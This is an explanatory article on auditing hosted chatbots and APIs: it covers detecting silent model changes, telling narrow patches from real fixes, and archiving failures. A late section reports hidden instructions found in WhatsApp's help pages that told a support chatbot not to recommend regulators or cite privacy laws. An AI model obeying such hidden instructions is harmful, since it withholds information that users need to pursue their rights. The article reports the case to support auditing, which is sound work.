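Using several prompts matters because when a prompt has two equally likely answers, three responses to it will all be the same a quarter of the time. If the answers are independent, this will happen for all five prompts at once only about one time in 1,000. In the live test, the researchers also counted a change only if the answers had been stable for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days after.

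One study monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to another with 14 billion. The name in the request stayed the same, but the switch was detectable from the output text alone. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. The two studies used different endpoints and thresholds, so this doesn't show that silent updates have become more common.

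In a wider search, the researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints. All 131 endpoints were inexpensive, so the share could be different for the most capable models. The method also requires control over the temperature, which several Claude models don't allow. It failed on two of OpenAI's open models at Amazon Bedrock, which hid the reasoning that came before the answer.

The table compares the four methods as their developers tested them. The last two also require the tester to have collected a baseline beforehand.

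| Method | Compared with | API answers per check | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing (Gao and colleagues) | Earlier answers or published weights | About 250, up to 50 tokens each | Under $1 per check |
| Rank-based uniformity test (Zhu and colleagues) | A local copy of the model | 100, plus 10,000 local answers | Not given |
| Log-probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) | Earlier log-probabilities | 10 in the laboratory test, one token each | $0.14 a year for hourly sampling |
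| Border inputs (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) | Earlier answers to the same prompts | 15, one token each | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |

The two yearly costs are based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. A tester should also read the provider's terms before starting, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies they examined either restricted benchmarking or had clauses about competing products that might cover benchmarking.

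### From a detected change to the reported failure

If one of these methods detects a change on Tuesday, after the model recommended an overdose to the parent but before it gave the journalist a safe answer, the journalist may have tested a different system. But the detected change doesn't show that the model now recommends the overdose less often. Gao and colleagues could detect that a model had been fine-tuned on computer code from its continuations of Wikipedia passages alone, so a change in those continuations is little evidence of an update's purpose.

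A relevant change can occur without triggering an alarm. If the provider added a filter that blocks dangerous doses, the model's reply to the letter "x" would stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* argues that most realistic changes affect the first token, which is plausible for changes to the weights but not for a filter that acts on one subject.

If both the old and the new snapshot are available, the tester can alternate between them, sending each the dose question on the same day. Six overdoses in 300 answers from the old snapshot and none in 300 from the new one would give a p-value of about 0.03. Since the requests go through the same API at the same time, the model is the most likely cause of the difference, although the provider may use different settings for each snapshot. The result applies to the parent's chatbot only if the chatbot was using one of those snapshots.

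A snapshot may stay available elsewhere for a while after its developer retires it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until September 10. Anyone who keeps an open model's weights can run the old version indefinitely, though matching the original host's number format and software may be harder.

The chatbot is harder to test than the API. Its users usually can't see log-probabilities or set the temperature, so testers can only compare whole answers. This requires a few hundred answers from before the suspected change, and probably no one had collected them before the parent complained. Organisations that expect to check such reports could start collecting baselines now, using questions about children's medicines as well as general ones. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* similarly proposes that researchers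 publish a small set of probes with any paper that relies on a hosted model.

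## How can one tell a quiet patch from a real fix?

The best way is to test the chatbot on new questions of the same kind. After a narrow patch, the chatbot stops failing on the publicised question but fails on the new ones about as often as before, whereas after a real fix it fails less often on both. The test measures how broadly a change applies, but can't show why the provider made it or whether anyone meant to fix the publicised question.

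### Six ways to stop a failure

The table runs from the narrowest change to the broadest.

| Change | What it affects | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|
| Block on one query | That query and perhaps near copies | The query gets no AI answer, but a paraphrase still gets the wrong one |
| Output filter on particular words | Any answer that contains them | Answers stop partway or turn into an error, whatever the question |
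| Line in the system prompt | Whatever the line covers, in that product | A published prompt changes, or the app improves while the API doesn't |
| Corrected web source | Answers that rely on that page | The page or the cited links change, and other search tools may improve too |
| Training on the example | The example and close copies | The change arrives with a new snapshot, and the model may repeat the famous answer where it no longer fits |
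| General improvement | The whole type of question | New questions improve along with the original |

The first two changes can stop a wrong answer without producing a right one, so a tester should count right, wrong and missing answers separately.

### Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, to all its search users in the United States. People soon posted screenshots of absurd ones, including advice to use glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Pixel Envy's *Google’s A.I. Answers Said to Put Glue in Pizza* reports that Google was removing results by hand and calling some screenshots fake without saying which.

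In a later statement, *AI Overviews*, Google said that overviews about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression had never appeared. But it confirmed that the system had answered "How many rocks should I eat?" by drawing on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished, one of very few pages that dealt with the question.

Google also confirmed that it had removed responses that broke its content policies. It said it doesn't simply fix queries "one by one", and listed broader changes, such as limiting satire and forum posts as sources. Google didn't say which change applied to which query, so someone who searched for the rocks question a week later and found no overview couldn't tell whether Google had blocked that query or improved its handling of satire.

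Testing other silly questions would have helped only partly, because Google also stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query. If a dozen new silly questions also got no overview, the change was broad, but the system might still have answered them badly if it had shown one.

Google encouraged people who saw the fake screenshots to run the search themselves. This can expose a fake if the system hasn't changed since the screenshot was supposedly taken. But after Google began removing overviews, a search that returned no overview could mean either that the screenshot was forged or that it was real and Google had since removed the overview.

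### The names ChatGPT couldn't output

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT couldn't complete an answer containing the name David Mayer. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it stopped partway through, deleted the text already on the screen and displayed an error. An output filter would look like this to a user, since the model had already begun a normal answer. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error with the names of law professors Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley.

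OpenAI first said only that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later confirmed that one of its tools had flagged the name "David Mayer" by mistake and that it had fixed the problem. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that the other names still triggered the error. A tester who tried only Mayer's name after the repair would have seen no sign that the filter was still running.

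One of the other names was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. In 2023, ChatGPT had falsely said that he was found guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers say he had reported the bribes, according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI presumably blocked the name to stop the false claim, but a second report in the AI Incident Database quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company doesn't comment on individual cases.

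Such a filter would reduce the rate of false claims about Hood to zero even if the model itself had not changed. A tester could ask who was involved in the bribery case without naming anyone. If the answer broke off with the same error, the model had probably produced a blocked name, though not necessarily in a false accusation.

### Grok's surname

Grok has no surname, so when users asked what its surname was in July 2025, it searched the internet and found a meme about its own "MechaHitler" posts. When they asked "What do you think?", it looked up what xAI or Elon Musk had said. Willison (2025) reproduces the statement in which xAI confirmed both problems and said it had changed Grok's prompts to reduce them.

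xAI published the new lines on GitHub. One told Grok that its answers must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added "even when asked" to the second instruction, perhaps because users could still get the old result by telling Grok to search.

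xAI announced this patch, so it wasn't quiet, but it shows how much a published prompt can reveal. The second line covers any question about Grok's identity, so a tester should expect answers to "What is your middle name?" to improve as well. The line works by keeping search results away from the model, so the model might be just as likely as before to treat a meme as true if a user pasted it into the chat.

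### Counting the r's in "strawberry"

Counting letters is hard for language models because one token can contain several. In August 2024, Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* quoted an exchange in which ChatGPT still answered that "strawberry" has two r's after the user had spelled out the word.

Anthropic's first known remedy for Claude's letter-counting errors was a line in the system prompt. In May 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the line, which told Claude to number each letter before giving a total. *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (Breunig, 2025) found that the line was gone when Claude 4 came out that month, but that Claude still answered the strawberry question correctly. Breunig concluded that Anthropic had almost certainly moved the fix into training. That is plausible, but Anthropic didn't confirm it, and "strawberry" is the only word Breunig mentions trying.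 By then many web pages gave the answer as three, so Claude may have learned the answer without getting better at counting letters.

Changing the word helps to separate counting from recall. In *How many rs in strawberrry*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users reported that all the Gemini 2.0 models they tried answered three for this misspelling, which has four r's. This looks like a memorised answer, but one model's reply repeated the word with its normal spelling, so the model may have treated the extra letter as a typo. A different real word makes a cleaner test because it has no typo to correct.

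In 2026, ChatGPT's official X account announced that ChatGPT could finally count the r's in "strawberry". Users then got wrong answers for "cranberry", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple … test*. "Cranberry" also has three r's, so a model that answered "three" for every berry would have got it right. The wrong answers are consistent with a fix that applied only to "strawberry". But people who got a correct count for "cranberry" had little reason to post it, so we can't tell from the screenshots how often ChatGPT failed.

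Larger tests show that some models had acquired the general skill and others hadn't. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked models to count one letter in each of 20 short passages, with five attempts at each. OpenAI's o1 was right at least once on every passage, compared with 30% of passages for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 15% for GPT-4o. Reasoning before answering wasn't enough by itself, since the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored only 5%.

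### The car wash puzzle

On February 15, 2026, someone posted that four chat assistants had recommended walking to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Several people tested the puzzle as it quickly spread.

*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026), published four days after the post, reports the results of asking each model the question ten times without a system prompt. Five models answered correctly every time, and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% chose to drive. The model results are a useful baseline because there had been little time to train new models on discussion of the puzzle.

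A prompt alone could remove the failure. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a version of the question 20 times under each of six conditions. The model was never right without a system prompt. It was right 85% of the time when instructed to set out the situation, task, action and result, and every time when the prompt also included details about the user and a role for the model.

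Such a fix can also be fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested the same kind of instruction on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model gave 100 correct answers out of 100 when the instruction was used alone, but none out of 20 and six out of 20 when it was placed inside two versions of a long prompt like those in real products. So an instruction that prevents a failure today could stop working when the provider adds unrelated text around it.

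*The Carwash Test, Part II*, a blog post by chorrocks, tracked the puzzle in consumer apps between March and May. DeepSeek's R1 model failed in April and passed in May. Mistral's chatbot got worse, going from two correct modes out of three to none after the company changed its default model. chorrocks doesn't claim to know whether DeepSeek targeted the puzzle. Each result also came from a single run, and an unchanged model that is right half the time will fail the first run and pass the second in a quarter of such comparisons.

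By July, researchers had tested new questions with the same structure. For *The Model Says Walk* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday choices. One version of each pair has an unstated requirement that rules out the tempting option, and a small edit removes that requirement in the other. For example, replacing a couch with a lamp changes whether a person can carry the object home. Human raters confirmed that each edit changed which choice was better.

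On the 16 pairs most like the car wash question, where something has to be at the destination, the ten models chose correctly 73% of the time when that requirement applied. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right, GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout was right 28% of the time. Opus 4.6 had already answered the original question correctly ten times out of ten in February, so a later patch probably doesn't explain its success.

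The other half of each pair is a control. A model that always recommended driving would solve the car wash puzzle without any understanding of it, and would also tell someone to drive 50 metres to buy a gift card there. Li and colleagues therefore measure selectivity:

S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is how often the model gives the cautious answer, such as "drive", when the requirement applies, and p_R is how often it does so when the requirement is absent. The model that always answers "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0. Across all 100 pairs, Opus 4.6 had a p_A of 1.00 and a p_R of 0.18, for a selectivity of 0.82. Human raters scored 0.87.

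Controls can show that an apparent fix is false. When Li and colleagues told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the main resource in the question was unavailable, its accuracy hardly changed on questions where the requirement applied. But it chose the cautious option far more often on the control questions, which had no such requirement, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

Comparisons across dates also need the same set-up. In Wunderlich's test, the open model GPT-OSS-120B was right once in ten tries. Li and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to "walk" and "drive" after a fixed ending, and "drive" was more likely in all six wordings. The model's weights are public and the two tests used different formats and distances, so the difference is not evidence of a fix. Someone comparing the results without those details could easily have reported a fix.

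### Setting up the test

Suppose a chatbot becomes notorious for getting one question wrong. The user has a flight that leaves at 12:30 a.m. on Friday and asks which evening to go to the airport. The right answer is Thursday, but the chatbot usually says Friday, and the user would miss the flight by almost a day. A month later, people report that it answers correctly.

The tester needs four sets of questions. The first is the original question, word for word. The second rewords it but keeps the same flight, since wording alone can change an answer. The third contains new situations that require the same step, such as a train at 12:10 a.m. on Tuesday or a ticket sale that closes just after midnight on March 1. The fourth contains controls, such as a flight at 11:30 p.m. on Friday, for which Friday evening is right. A chatbot that had only learned to name the day before would fail the controls.

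As with paraphrases, many new questions with a few reruns each are better than a handful repeated often. The tester should write the questions before seeing any answers and keep them unpublished, so that they stay out of training data. Picking only questions that the model gets wrong would bias the result. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 impossible tasks, such as refuelling an electric car at a petrol station. The best model avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, but the researchers had kept questions that a strong model failed, so the scores don't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use.

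Any AI grader should receive the correct answer to each question separately. In one check by Li and colleagues, a grader that was given the hidden requirement for each pair of questions marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on the versions without that requirement.

The following results are invented. Each figure comes from 100 answers, collected with the same settings before and after the reported repair.

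| Questions | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, 100 reruns | 60% | 0% |
| 10 paraphrases, 10 reruns each | 58% | 12% |
| 50 new situations, 2 reruns each | 56% | 54% |
| 50 controls, 2 reruns each | 3% | 4% |

The model has clearly improved on the original question. With no failures in 100 reruns, its failure rate there is now probably below 3%. On the new situations it improved by only two percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way if the answers are independent. This is a narrow patch, because the results exclude a general improvement anywhere near the 60 points gained on the original question, though not one of up to about 16 points.

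The paraphrases help to identify the kind of change. A block on the exact query would have left them failing about 58% of the time, but their failure rate fell to 12%. This suggests something that recognises the topic, such as a line in the system prompt or training on the viral example. If the same snapshot still fails on the original query through the API without the system prompt, the improvement more likely comes from that prompt or other software around the model. Results on the controls barely changed, so the chatbot hasn't simply started naming the day before.

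If the failure rate in the new situations had also dropped to 5%, with the controls still at 4%, the tester could call it a general fix for this type of question. If the controls had instead risen to 50%, the chatbot would only have exchanged one mistake for another. If flights had improved but trains hadn't, the change would be somewhere between a patch and a general fix.

Results from before the suspected patch are often the hardest to get. Someone may have saved answers to the original question, but nobody will have asked the new ones. The tester can run them on the old snapshot if it is still available. If it isn't, a chatbot that now gets the original question right and the new ones wrong may not have changed at all. The original question may always have been easier, and the first report may have described a rare failure.

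### Altered puzzles and memorised answers

Researchers use the same reasoning to test whether models solve well-known puzzles or remember the answers. Malek and colleagues took 97 famous puzzles and made them trivial with small edits. One puzzle asks whether 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons can all end up the same colour if two of different colours both turn the third colour when they meet. They can't, and the proof takes some thought. With 15 purple and 15 yellow, the answer is obviously yes, because each purple one can meet a yellow one.

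For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers also moved the trivial version to a new setting, with rival football fans in place of the chameleons. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the nine models.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

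All nine models did better when the trivial version no longer resembled the famous one. They could often do the reasoning, but the familiar wording seems to have led them to give the old solution. The effect was small for o3, one of the newest models in the test. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes a similar set of puzzles altered from 25 classics.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, June 2026) reported the same pattern in newer models. One of its 30 riddles is about a cowboy who arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version the cowboy leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People answered 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones correctly.

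To test for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. They didn't use any model's extended thinking mode, so the gap may be smaller in products that reason before answering. But Nezhurina et al. (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, found strong fluctuations in reasoning models when they varied simple problems without making them harder.

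Altered questions can mislead if they have more than one sensible answer. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, reported that models did much worse on school mathematics problems after the researchers added an irrelevant sentence. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the experiment with new sentences and at first found a similar drop. But many of the new sentences could reasonably have affected the answer. When the study kept only the 117 of 945 that a second model judged irrelevant, the drop nearly disappeared. The two models used as judges often disagreed about which sentences to keep, but the drop nearly disappeared with either one's selection. Anyone testing a patch should therefore check that each new question has only one reasonable answer.

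### When a narrow patch is reasonable

A provider can add a narrow patch in good faith. If a chatbot is accusing a real person of bribery, every repetition can do more damage, and a filter can stop it long before a new model is ready. But the filter can also block harmless mentions of the person's name, as happened with the name David Mayer. A provider can also begin with a quick patch and follow it with a broader change. Breunig thinks Anthropic works this way, adding temporary lines to the prompt until the next model is trained. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, similarly suggests reading a system prompt as a list of things the model used to do wrong.

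A reported failure may also disappear without the provider trying to fix it. New models are often better at many things at once, which could explain DeepSeek's improvement on the car wash puzzle. Or the viral example, along with thousands of posts explaining the right answer, may have entered the next model's training data without anyone deliberately including it. Li and colleagues warn that this may have raised some of their scores. The model would then answer the original question correctly but still fail new ones, just as if it had been deliberately trained on the example.

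Timing can rule out some of these explanations. If the failure stops within hours and the snapshot hasn't changed, the model can't have learned the answer in training. The provider may have added a block or a line to the prompt, or a chatbot with web search might have found an article about its own mistake. Rerunning the original question with search off, if the product allows it, can distinguish these causes.

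## What should be recorded and archived when a failure is seen?

Anyone who sees a chatbot fail should save the whole conversation, the exact time and the settings before doing anything else. The provider can change or withdraw almost everything else that might explain the failure, sometimes within hours. A good record lets other people test the right system, even if they can't reproduce the failure, and it may be the only evidence left once the model is gone.

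### Recording a failure in an app

The table shows what the parent could have recorded after the chatbot recommended the overdose. The details are invented.

| What to record | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation, as copied text and screenshots, with any attachments | 11 messages and a photo of the bottle | Earlier messages may have caused the mistake, and the photo shows the medicine's strength |
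| Time and time zone | December 1, 2026, 9:14 p.m. UTC | A faulty instruction or server may be in use for only a few hours |
| Product, device and app version | Phone app, with the version number from its settings page | A change may reach the website before the phone app |
| Plan and recent use | Free plan, about 30 messages since noon | The chatbot may switch models when a user reaches a limit |
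| Country and language | United Kingdom, English | Features and limits differ between countries |
| Model name and thinking level on the screen | Default model, fastest level | Another level may use a different model or less reasoning |
| Memory and instructions | Memory on, with a copy of the saved text | The software may add this text to the prompt |
| Tools and sources | Web search on, two links in the answer | The mistake may come from a web page that somebody later corrects |
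| Number of attempts | First answer, no retries | A failure on the first try suggests a higher failure rate than one that took 50 tries |

The parent should copy the conversation first, then the settings, and only then ask again in a new chat. Requesting another answer in the same chat may hide the original, and changing the settings before copying them could lose a condition that a tester needs to match. Sending feedback through the app also helps, because the provider may be able to use it to find the conversation in its own records, as Anthropic did with the Claude Code transcripts.

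App versions and error codes are easy to overlook, but companies use them to diagnose problems. Duong (2026) reports in *WhatsApp collects more data from customer support and the official chatbot* that WhatsApp's privacy policy for Ireland now covers this information when someone contacts customer service.

If the parent doesn't know something, writing "unknown" is better than working it out later from memory. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) follows a similar rule, keeping the model names requested at the time and never replacing them with names from another session.

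On a computer, the browser's developer tools can save a file of the data that the provider's server sent, which may include details the page doesn't display. The file can also contain login codes, so the parent shouldn't post it publicly.

### Recording an API call

A program can save every request and response automatically. It should keep them whole, because nobody knows in advance which field will matter.

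| Field | What it can show | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, system prompt, tools and parameters | What the tester sent | Tester |
| Requested model identifier | Whether the tester asked for an alias or a snapshot | Tester |
| Returned model identifier | Which model the provider reports using | Provider |
| Seed | The starting point for the random choices, if the API accepts one | Tester, though the provider decides how to use it |
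| Request ID | Where the provider can find the request in its logs | Provider |
| Backend fingerprint | A label for the configuration that produced the answer | Provider |
| Stop reason | Whether the answer ended normally, ran out of space or met a filter | Provider |
| Times, errors, retries and time limits | What happened on the tester's side | Tester |

Outsiders cannot verify any field that the provider supplies. For example, whoever runs a server with the software vLLM can replace the fingerprint with any text or leave it out. According to vLLM's documentation, the default fingerprint includes the software version and a short hash of the configuration, which covers the model and its number format.

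A seed doesn't guarantee the same answer. Microsoft calls its seed feature "best effort" and warns that answers generally become less repeatable when the request allows a longer output. It advises developers to watch the fingerprint for changes in the system behind the API.

In practice, fingerprints may change too often to help much. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 fingerprints from OpenAI's API between March and May 2026. They used six model names and kept the prompt, seed, account and temperature (0) the same. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints.

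One of the names, the dated snapshot "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", returned 163 fingerprints. The most common appeared in 8.4% of its responses, so two responses picked at random from those two months had at most an 8.4% chance of having the same fingerprint. OpenAI doesn't publicly document exactly what the fingerprint covers, and some of the variation may come from harmless differences between servers, so a new fingerprint is weak evidence that the model has changed.

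Fingerprints can still help identify the snapshot behind an alias. Of the 137 fingerprints that Ristea and Mavroudis collected from "gpt-4o", 121 also appeared with the August 2024 snapshot, and none appeared with the two other GPT-4o snapshots. Someone who had saved a fingerprint from the alias could probably have identified the snapshot that answered, but only because the researchers were collecting fingerprints from the snapshots at the same time.

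OpenAI now marks the fingerprint field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API doesn't return it. Since OpenAI recommends that API for new projects, developers who follow its advice will have no fingerprint to record.

Request IDs are still available, and OpenAI's *API Overview* lists them among the features that its APIs share. In a note added to the instructions for its Python library, OpenAI (2025) explains that a program has to catch the error to get the ID of a failed request, so a program that doesn't will lose the ID. Outsiders can't look up a request ID, but they can ask the provider to check it, which makes faking one risky.

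The tester's own software can also cause what looks like a failure. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) withdrew a finding that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. The testing program had cut off any answer that took more than 60 seconds and logged it as a connection failure. Reasoning models often take a long time to answer, so the time limit was the most likely cause. Sarkar couldn't confirm this because the host had since removed the models.

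For an agent that works on files, the record should also include those files. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026), a study of AI-written changes to software, records the prompts, settings, model identifiers and the files each model received. It warns that nobody can guarantee the same outputs even with this record.

### The hidden instructions on WhatsApp's help pages

A chatbot's instructions can disappear as quickly as its answers. On October 8, 2026, Redact, a company that sells software for deleting personal data, found instructions for an AI in WhatsApp's help pages, in text that browsers never displayed. Saltman (2026), in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, reports that Redact then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and saved a copy of each. It found 102 hidden blocks of text on 80 pages.

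Most of the blocks were harmless. But one, on the page about deleting an account, told the AI not to recommend contacting a data protection authority or any other regulator. That block covered people who couldn't delete their accounts because they had lost their phone or number. Another block told the AI not to cite privacy laws once a user had mentioned a lawyer or a lawsuit, even if the user brought them up. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) points out that WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe tells users they can complain to a regulator.

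Both instructions were still on the pages at 21:40 UTC on October 15. When Redact checked again at 02:08 UTC on October 18, all 102 blocks were gone. Because Redact had noted the exact times, it could narrow the removal to a window of just over 52 hours.

*WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Internet Archive's October 9 copy of the account-deletion page contains the sentence about regulators and its October 18 copy does not. This independent evidence matters because Redact sells a deletion service and could benefit from the story. The total of 102 blocks depends on Redact's own copies unless someone checks the other 79 pages in the same way.

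The hidden text also carried the label "HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude". "LLM" stands for large language model, so the label suggested from the start that the text was meant for a chatbot (Rijo, 2026, *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*). WIRED reported the findings on October 19. According to Saltman's account of that report, WhatsApp confirmed that the instructions were for its support chatbot and said a bug, which it had fixed, had made them appear on the pages.

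The saved pages prove what the instructions were, but not how the chatbot answered. Redact didn't test the chatbot, and The Hacker News says it is unknown whether the chatbot ever followed the instructions. To find out, someone would need records of conversations from before the removal in which a user who had lost their phone asked for help.

The removal doesn't show that the chatbot's behaviour changed, either. WhatsApp said the bug exposed the instructions on public pages, so the chatbot may still receive them. A rerun now would test the chatbot with its current instructions, which may differ from the exposed ones.

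### Making a copy that others can trust

The Internet Archive could copy WhatsApp's help pages because they were public, but it can't log in to the parent's account. If the parent creates a public share link, someone can ask the Archive to save that page, then check that the copy shows the conversation. The copy might stay online after the parent deletes the link, so the parent should make sure the conversation contains nothing private before sharing it.

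A hash can show that nobody has changed a private file. The parent could hash the transcript and send the hash to the journalist that evening. If the parent released the transcript later, the journalist could hash it again and confirm that the file was the same. A timestamping service offers stronger evidence by signing the hash together with the time. The parent should keep the original files, because social networks often compress images, which changes their hashes.

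A dated hash can rule out some kinds of forgery. If a transcript's hash is from December 1, nobody can have copied the transcript's wording from a news story published on December 3. But the hash can't show that the overdose really happened, since a forger can calculate the hash of a fake just as easily.

Hashes can also help rule out explanations for a change. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models to make investment decisions about start-ups in September 2025 and again a year later. The snapshot "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" favoured founders from elite universities both times, but the effect shrank by about a fifth. The two prompt files were byte-for-byte identical, so a change in the prompts couldn't explain the difference.

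It was harder to confirm which models had answered in 2025, because the program hadn't saved the model names returned with the answers. Facchini had to rely on the program's code and old billing records. For three of the four models, the number of input tokens billed matched the study's records to within a few percent. Facchini couldn't check the fourth, GPT-4.1, because OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough. Saving a copy of the usage page at the time would have given Facchini a second source.

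Providers could make records much more trustworthy by signing their models' answers. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a system in which the model runs inside a protected part of the hardware. The hardware signs each answer with a key tied to the exact weights and configuration. Anyone could then check which system produced a disputed answer without seeing the weights, which a screenshot alone would not allow. The method needs special hardware and the provider's cooperation, and it doesn't protect against a provider that controls the whole signing system.

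### When the model disappears

Sarkar tested how consistently models identify the structure of a prompt, collecting the main results between May 30 and June 11, 2026. By August 17, the host had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models that the study named. Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, so could still recalculate how much they varied and how accurate they were. Sarkar writes that with only summary tables, "half this paper would be unfalsifiable". But the program began saving raw outputs only partway through, so it kept none for two of the 22 prompts.

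Raw answers also let researchers correct their own mistakes. In Facchini's study, 251 of the 248,400 answers didn't follow the required format. Because the full text was available, Facchini could extract their decisions with a fixed rule. Discarding these answers would have biased one model's results, because its badly formatted answers were more common for some kinds of founder.

If the snapshot name isn't recorded at the time, it may also be impossible to recover later. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026), a study of how models handle genetic resistance to drugs, used undated aliases for the hosted models. The researchers can't recover the snapshot names, so only the dates and the saved answers help to identify what they tested.

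Providers usually announce when they will retire a model, but the notice can be short. Facchini compared the minimum notice that companies state in their documentation with the notice they gave for the models in the study.

| Company | Stated minimum notice | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for mistral-large-2411 |
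| Google | None for stable models | About 3.5 months for gemini-2.0-flash |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date found for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still available |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. It plans to shut down the GPT-4.1 snapshot on January 14, 2027. Someone who saw a failure in that snapshot on December 1, 2026 would have just over six weeks to test it. Testers should therefore do the full batch of reruns as soon as they can and save every answer, including the safe ones, which later testers will need as a baseline.

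An old name may also keep working after the model is withdrawn. According to a notice Facchini found in Google's changelog, requests for "gemini-3.7-flash" have gone to "gemini-3.8-flash" since October 8, 2026. Facchini says the API's response doesn't show the switch. But the requests in the October tests used the newer name, so the tests aren't evidence of what the API returns for the old one.

The provider's changelog and any published system prompt are worth saving on the day of the failure. For example, OpenAI's changelog dates the API release of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to November 17, 2026. A tester who knows exactly when a failure occurred can look for changes shortly before or after it, though a changelog may leave some out.

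### Keeping the model itself

The eight withdrawn models in Sarkar's main results were open models, so someone with a copy of the weights could still run them. Sarkar's statement that nobody can query the withdrawn models again is true only of the host's versions.

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that the openness researchers need depends on what they want to show. A closed model is enough for an existence proof, which shows only that something can happen. A genuine record of the parent's conversation would prove that the chatbot gave the overdose at least once. But measuring how a model usually behaves requires a stable version, and Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed provider that gave enough assurance of stability. For closed models, they recommend recording the date and approximate version,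 which at least lets later readers know when not to expect the same behaviour.

Published model weights may not stay online, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to note where and when they downloaded the weights and, if possible, keep a copy. Researchers should also record the hardware and software they used.

Saved weights alone won't recreate an app that also used a hidden system prompt, filters or web search, and running the largest models takes hardware that few testers can afford.

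### A package for later testers

*ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that papers relying on hosted models come with a drift-audit artifact, a small package for checking later whether the system has changed. The package contains probes that test behavior that should stay the same, such as whether the model refuses a certain request or produces output in the right format. It also contains a script that reruns these tests and a machine-readable record of how the researchers obtained their results.

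To archive the overdose failure, a tester could package the dose question with ten questions about other medicines, the saved answers, the settings and the script. If the overdose answer later stopped appearing and the other answers also shifted, the system had probably changed more broadly. The proposal predicts that such packages would help researchers find out faster why a result stopped reproducing, but presents this as a claim to test.

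The package should include some questions that the tester asked on more than one date. Jhang collected one model's answers in two periods and kept the records apart, but never repeated a question across the periods. Readers therefore can't tell whether differences between the periods come from a change in the model or from the different questions. Asking even a few of the same questions in both periods would have made the comparison easier.

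### Reporting the failure

A record is most useful when it reaches someone who can act on it. Longpre and colleagues propose a form that distinguishes incidents from flaws, which would suit the parent's report. If the overdose harmed the child, the conversation documents the incident, while a batch of reruns helps show whether the chatbot has a lasting flaw. A report should separate what the person saw from what they think caused it.

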